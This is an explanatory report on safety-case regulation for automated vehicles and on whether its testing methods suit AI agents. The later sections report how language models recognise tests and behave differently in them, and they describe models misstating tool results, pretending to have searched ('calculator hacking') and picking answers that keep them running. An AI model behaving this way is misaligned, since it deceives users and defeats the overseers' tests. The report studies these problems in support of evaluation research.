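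Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. Under a Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose scenarios from the system description, the safety concept and the safety claims, and run them virtually. SAE, the engineering standards body, went further and proposed letting assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges, including at the edge of the ODD and outside it, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

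A few such tests work best when the assessor suspects a specific weakness. If a car fails in 1% of the cases an assessor might pick, 20 random tests have only an 18% chance of finding a failure. An assessor who has noticed that the track trials all took place at midday can ask for a test in low sun.

The rules still have gaps. In September, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. It asked whether the section on assessment should be kept, changed or removed. The guidance meant to make authorities' decisions more uniform is also unfinished. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), which would be after Regulation 185 is due to enter into force.

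### EU, Chinese and US rules

The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, whose stated purpose is more prescriptive than the UN provisions on coverage. The regulation is meant to set the parameters that both manufacturers and authorities use for the relevant traffic scenarios, and the criteria for assessing validation results, particularly those from virtual tools. If the law specifies the parameters of a cut-in, a manufacturer has less freedom to leave out the sideways speed. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, includes a separate appendix on generating scenarios and measuring coverage.

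*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It changed the annex on assessing compliance and added one on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The amendment is in force, so EU manufacturers already have a legal duty to document their safety case, even before Regulation 185 takes effect.

China's counterpart is the national standard GB 44721-2026. In January, China's representative told the UN working group that its national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions to suit its regulatory system. A safety case written for Regulation 185 would therefore be a starting point in China, but a manufacturer couldn't assume it would be enough.

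The United States voted for GTR 26, but this did not make a safety case compulsory for US manufacturers. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance instead, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods and monitoring after deployment. Its call for comments opened on 31 July 2026 and runs for a year, though it may be extended. According to a US Department of Transportation notice, NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for automated vehicles for three years, in a streamlined form. The US approach thus puts more weight on monitoring after release, when crash reports can reveal weaknesses in a safety argument that no authority had to approve beforehand.

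### How monitoring can overturn the argument

Fleet data can test a safety case's predictions. The cut-in claim implies that the cars will average at most two collisions in close cut-ins per million scenarios. If they had six in the first million, the claim would be in serious doubt, because the probability of six or more would be below 2% if the claim were true.

The smaller claims can fail much sooner. The safety case assumes that close cut-ins make up at most 0.118% of operation, or 118 per 100,000 scenarios. Suppose an update makes the car leave longer gaps, more drivers move into them, and the developer logs 200 close cut-ins in the next 100,000 scenarios. The developer then knows this part of the argument is wrong before anyone has been hurt. If nothing else has changed, the limit on collisions rises from 13 to at least 22 per million.

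A single collision can also defeat the argument, even if the rate stays within the target. If engineers rebuild the collision in the simulator and the simulated car avoids it because the simulator doesn't model glare, they no longer have reason to trust any test the car passed in simulated low sun, including thousands of runs unrelated to the crash. A safety case should therefore record which claims depend on which simulator models, so that engineers can tell which claims are affected when they find a flaw in a model.

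Regulation 185 would require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after release, and to fit cars with a system that stores safety data. The European Commission has used a dataset of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test indicators that might give a warning before a crash. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. Such indicators can show that a fleet is driving with smaller safety margins than was assumed in its safety case. They are less useful as an alarm for individual crashes, because crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false.

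Drafters disagree about when a problem is serious enough to report as an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification on reporting of unreasonable risks to safety* summarises one proposal, which includes deviations, degradations and performance limits that affect driving within the ODD if the events behind them present an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variability. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed including such problems only if an analysis of their frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk.

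SAE's version would spare authorities many reports of harmless quirks, but a manufacturer doesn't know how often a newly discovered fault occurs. After one collision in a million scenarios, the true rate could be from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. A manufacturer that waits for a reliable frequency may keep relying on a safety case whose argument has already failed. It would be safer to immediately report any fault that defeats part of the argument and estimate its frequency afterwards.

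Developers also need a way to add new cases to their tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance on turning incidents into new scenarios was still in progress in spring 2026. Repeating only the exact crash would not show whether the repair also works in similar situations.

### Flexible criteria or fixed thresholds?

The first argument for flexible criteria is that systems vary. A parking system and a motorway lorry have different ODDs, so a list of scenarios that suits one would be useless for the other. The carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the UN rules partly because a safety-case approach leaves room for innovation. Both have an interest in such rules, but fixed criteria also have technical problems. Manufacturers can raise a coverage percentage by widening the bands they count, so a legal minimum of 95% might encourage coarse measurement. Developers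 can also tune a car to a fixed list of known test cases.

A fixed limit on rare harm would have another weakness. Test driving before release can't establish a death rate, so manufacturers would have to rely largely on argument to show that they meet the limit, and a precise legal number might make a weak argument look like a measurement.

Supporters of fixed thresholds can point out that flexible criteria let the manufacturer choose both the metric and the target, leaving an authority with fewer engineers to explain why they are inadequate. Two authorities may reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and outsiders can't easily compare two cars whose makers measured different things. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) raises a related doubt about how far the many existing approaches to testing allow objective conclusions about safety.

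Fixed criteria can work for particular situations. The older UN regulation on lane keeping defines its benchmark driver so exactly that anyone can calculate whether a car must avoid a given cut-in, and a manufacturer can't dispute the result. But the benchmark sets no limit on how often the car may fail, and it doesn't help with situations that nobody has written down.

Fixing the rules of evidence would make more sense than fixing a single coverage figure. Regulators could define what counts as a failure, set a minimum confidence level, require manufacturers to state their targets before testing, and have someone else pick the paired trials at random. They could also accept a simulated pass in place of a missing track test only if paired trials have checked the simulator under similar conditions. Manufacturers would still choose scenarios and metrics to suit their cars, but a sceptic could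 recalculate the result.

The Commission's proposals of April 2026 encourage manufacturers to show how they calculated the sample size only for tests with human participants, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For scenarios, manufacturers would explain their choice and justify the total, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission removed the references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Asking for a calculation there too would still allow the number of tests to differ between manufacturers. In the cut-in example, it would have shown that 300 track trials were far too few to support a claim of 2 collisions per million.

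## Do these methods carry over to AI agents that work in software?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system. The terms used for vehicles carry over fairly well. The simulator is a test environment in which another language model plays the user and the tools return simulated results. Field testing is real use. The ODD is the range of permitted tasks. For example, an airline might let its customer-service agent change bookings but not waive fees.

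Scenarios are harder to define for software agents than for vehicles. A few numbers can describe one car cutting in front of another, but a customer can word a request in many ways, leave the important detail until the fifth message or ask for two things that conflict. Nobody has agreed on parameters and ranges for such conversations, so testers have no total to divide by when they calculate coverage.

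The operational profile also shifts as users discover what a model can do, and some users look for requests that make it misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

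### Simulated customers are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same 165 problems to a customer-service agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, solving up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulated user with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, when the agent would fail in about 36 with people.

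The simulated users were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by describing realistic behaviour in the simulator's instructions. Some traits became more human, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

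The rule for what counts as success added another error. An agent passes if the company's database ends up in the expected state, but people judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgement can also be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

The size of the gap also depends on the task and the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so applying the same correction to every score would make some scores less accurate. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Zhou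 and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks in each domain. If testers picked those tasks at random within each domain and difficulty level, they could use the results as paired trials to correct the simulated score.

### When the system recognises the test

In driving, the reality gap comes from errors in the simulated sensors, roads and traffic. A language model can add another source of error, because it may recognise that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

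Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11% of tests but 0.96% of real tasks. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.11%. A more detailed simulator would help only if it also made the tests harder to recognise. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, if an agent misbehaves in them because its actions there have no consequences.

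*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real conversations. Each model received records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose. The score is the probability that a random test looks more test-like to the model than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors, so more recent releases are unlikely to be worse at recognising tests.

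These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which can become more common during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the share of one model's responses with signs of awareness rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one.

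A model can also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple formula applied to the internal activity of six open models could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would show it. The formula may partly detect the style of exam questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested. Even so, a model that never mentions testing could still have recognised the test.

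### Does recognition change the results?

Some developers have already discounted their own tests for this reason. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's output often described the situation as a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in real situations.

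Researchers can test the effect of recognition more directly by finding a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and reducing it while the model works. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some staged situations, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the later model Claude Mythos Preview, states that internal signs of test recognition appeared in about 29% of audit conversations. Suppressing them made the model more cooperative with people trying to misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Changing a model's internal activity may also have side effects, so these experiments don't fully isolate the effect of recognition.

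Other studies found little or no change. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which compliance differed by more than 1% between settings in only five of 25 models, and another in which voicing awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of test, so developers can't apply a standard correction for it.

Making the test environment more realistic may not be enough to hide the test from a model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the environment, such as an implausible file system, from cues in the task itself. Testers can remove the first kind. But unlike a close cut-in, which occurs in ordinary traffic, many of the dangers they want to test arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test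 however well the testers build it.

### Building tests from real conversations

OpenAI avoids many of these cues by reusing real conversations, in a procedure that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to compare its forecast with what happened.

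This method samples real operation rather than searching for difficult cases. OpenAI's older tests, by contrast, use prompts that caused trouble in the past. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in response to 29.4% of those prompts in the harassment category, but in about 0.07% of its replies in real use. Sampling removes the need for a list of scenario parameters. Coverage then depends on how many conversations the testers replay and whether the audit detects what went wrong in them.

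The replayed conversations were hard to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. In the example of the agent that behaves better when it recognises a test, equal rates of recognition would remove the gap. But the rates would have to be equal in the situations that matter, since a model could miss most tests and still recognise the few that offer a chance to do harm.

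This check was also easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, made before a model's release, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation affects how test-like it looks, even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations written by models of the same family.

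### Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

The main trial concerned GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with a sample of about 700,000 real conversations. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
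|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting facts it has made up as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI's forecast implied that the rate of this behaviour would fall by more than 80%, but it tripled. For the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than OpenAI's forecasts. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11, but their average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

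OpenAI's summary emphasises cases where the rate changed by at least half. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the difficult prompts. The simulation's one miss was sexual content, which it predicted would fall with GPT-5.2 but which rose by two thirds. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not show a difference.

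The 12 out of 13 result is less useful for a release decision than it sounds, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. It also comes from comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors common to both simulations cancel out, as they do in the risk ratio for aircraft. If we instead compare the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the previous model's observed rates, eight forecasts imply a change of at least half, and only five of those have the right direction.

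Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones in April, before anyone on the team had seen the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. The forecasts from before the release did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The final forecasts beat only the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), and the team doesn't treat that result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

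To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Any difference from its observed rates then had to come from the test environment, which is the equivalent of the reality gap. They also compared its replies to old and new conversations to isolate the effect of the change in the operational profile. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the public service, and they have since fixed it. The changing profile had a small effect, but that may not last, because these models were similar and a major new ability could change what people ask for.

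These comparisons would not reveal a kind of deception that the graders overlook. The same graders label the simulated and the real replies, so both rates would be too low and may still agree.

### Misbehaviour nobody has listed

The audit also has to find kinds of misbehaviour that have no grader yet. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and a later run of the audit on simulated conversations found it. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

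The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that any kind it missed occurred in no more than about 0.003% of replies. That limit is nearly seven times the zero-failure bound for 700,000 trials, because they assume that the audit needs ten examples to notice a pattern and allow for up to ten new kinds. The limit also depends on the audit noticing every pattern that has ten examples. It applies to each kind separately, whereas a Good–Turing estimate would cover the combined share of all unseen kinds.

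Searching real use more selectively can reveal more failures. OpenAI also looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and found them about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Like any deliberate search, this finds examples to fix but doesn't by itself give a failure rate.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so they are a poor operational profile for agents.

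### Replaying tasks that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Testers can't simply repeat those calls, because files and websites have changed since the original run. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is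 about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulation can give the wrong failure rate even if a judge mistakes it for real use, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks. The simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the original record is less useful once the new model takes different actions.

Software companies can also test on current traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployment, in which a new model receives live requests but only the old model's answers reach users, and canary release, in which the new model handles a small fraction of live traffic. Shadow deployment keeps the operational profile up to date, but an agent tested this way still needs simulated tools, since two agents can't both cancel the same booking. A canary release is a true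 field test and, like other field tests, it tests rare events poorly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get past this limit by extrapolating. They use the fact that a model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Each request therefore has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which testers can estimate even if the first answer was harmless. This probability shows how close a passed test came to failure, as the smallest gap between vehicles does in a simulated cut-in.

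Small probabilities add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A few unusually risky requests can also account for most of the danger, so the forecast concentrates on the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *ψₙ* is the score that one request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

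$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

(The paper's last line has the sign of *b* reversed.) The paper fits the straight line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the number of requests expected in real use.

Suppose in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest request by 0.75. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should therefore have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

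Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

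In another experiment, they varied the instructions that developers give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it running. The average error was 5 percentage points. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently when it has a real task and tools.

The forecast depends on the assumption that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Suppose one kind of request is very likely to succeed but makes up only 1 in 50,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing none, and the ten highest scores would not reveal the omission, although 100,000 real requests would include about two. The assumption fails if attackers learn from each refusal, or if the model recognises the test requests and answers them more cautiously.

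Replayed conversations could supply more representative requests, but the method then requires sampling many responses. Jones and colleagues needed at least 100 responses per request to estimate *p* for open-ended answers, which comes to at least a million for 10,000 requests. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models that are now several generations old. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would extend the line a thousand times further than they checked.
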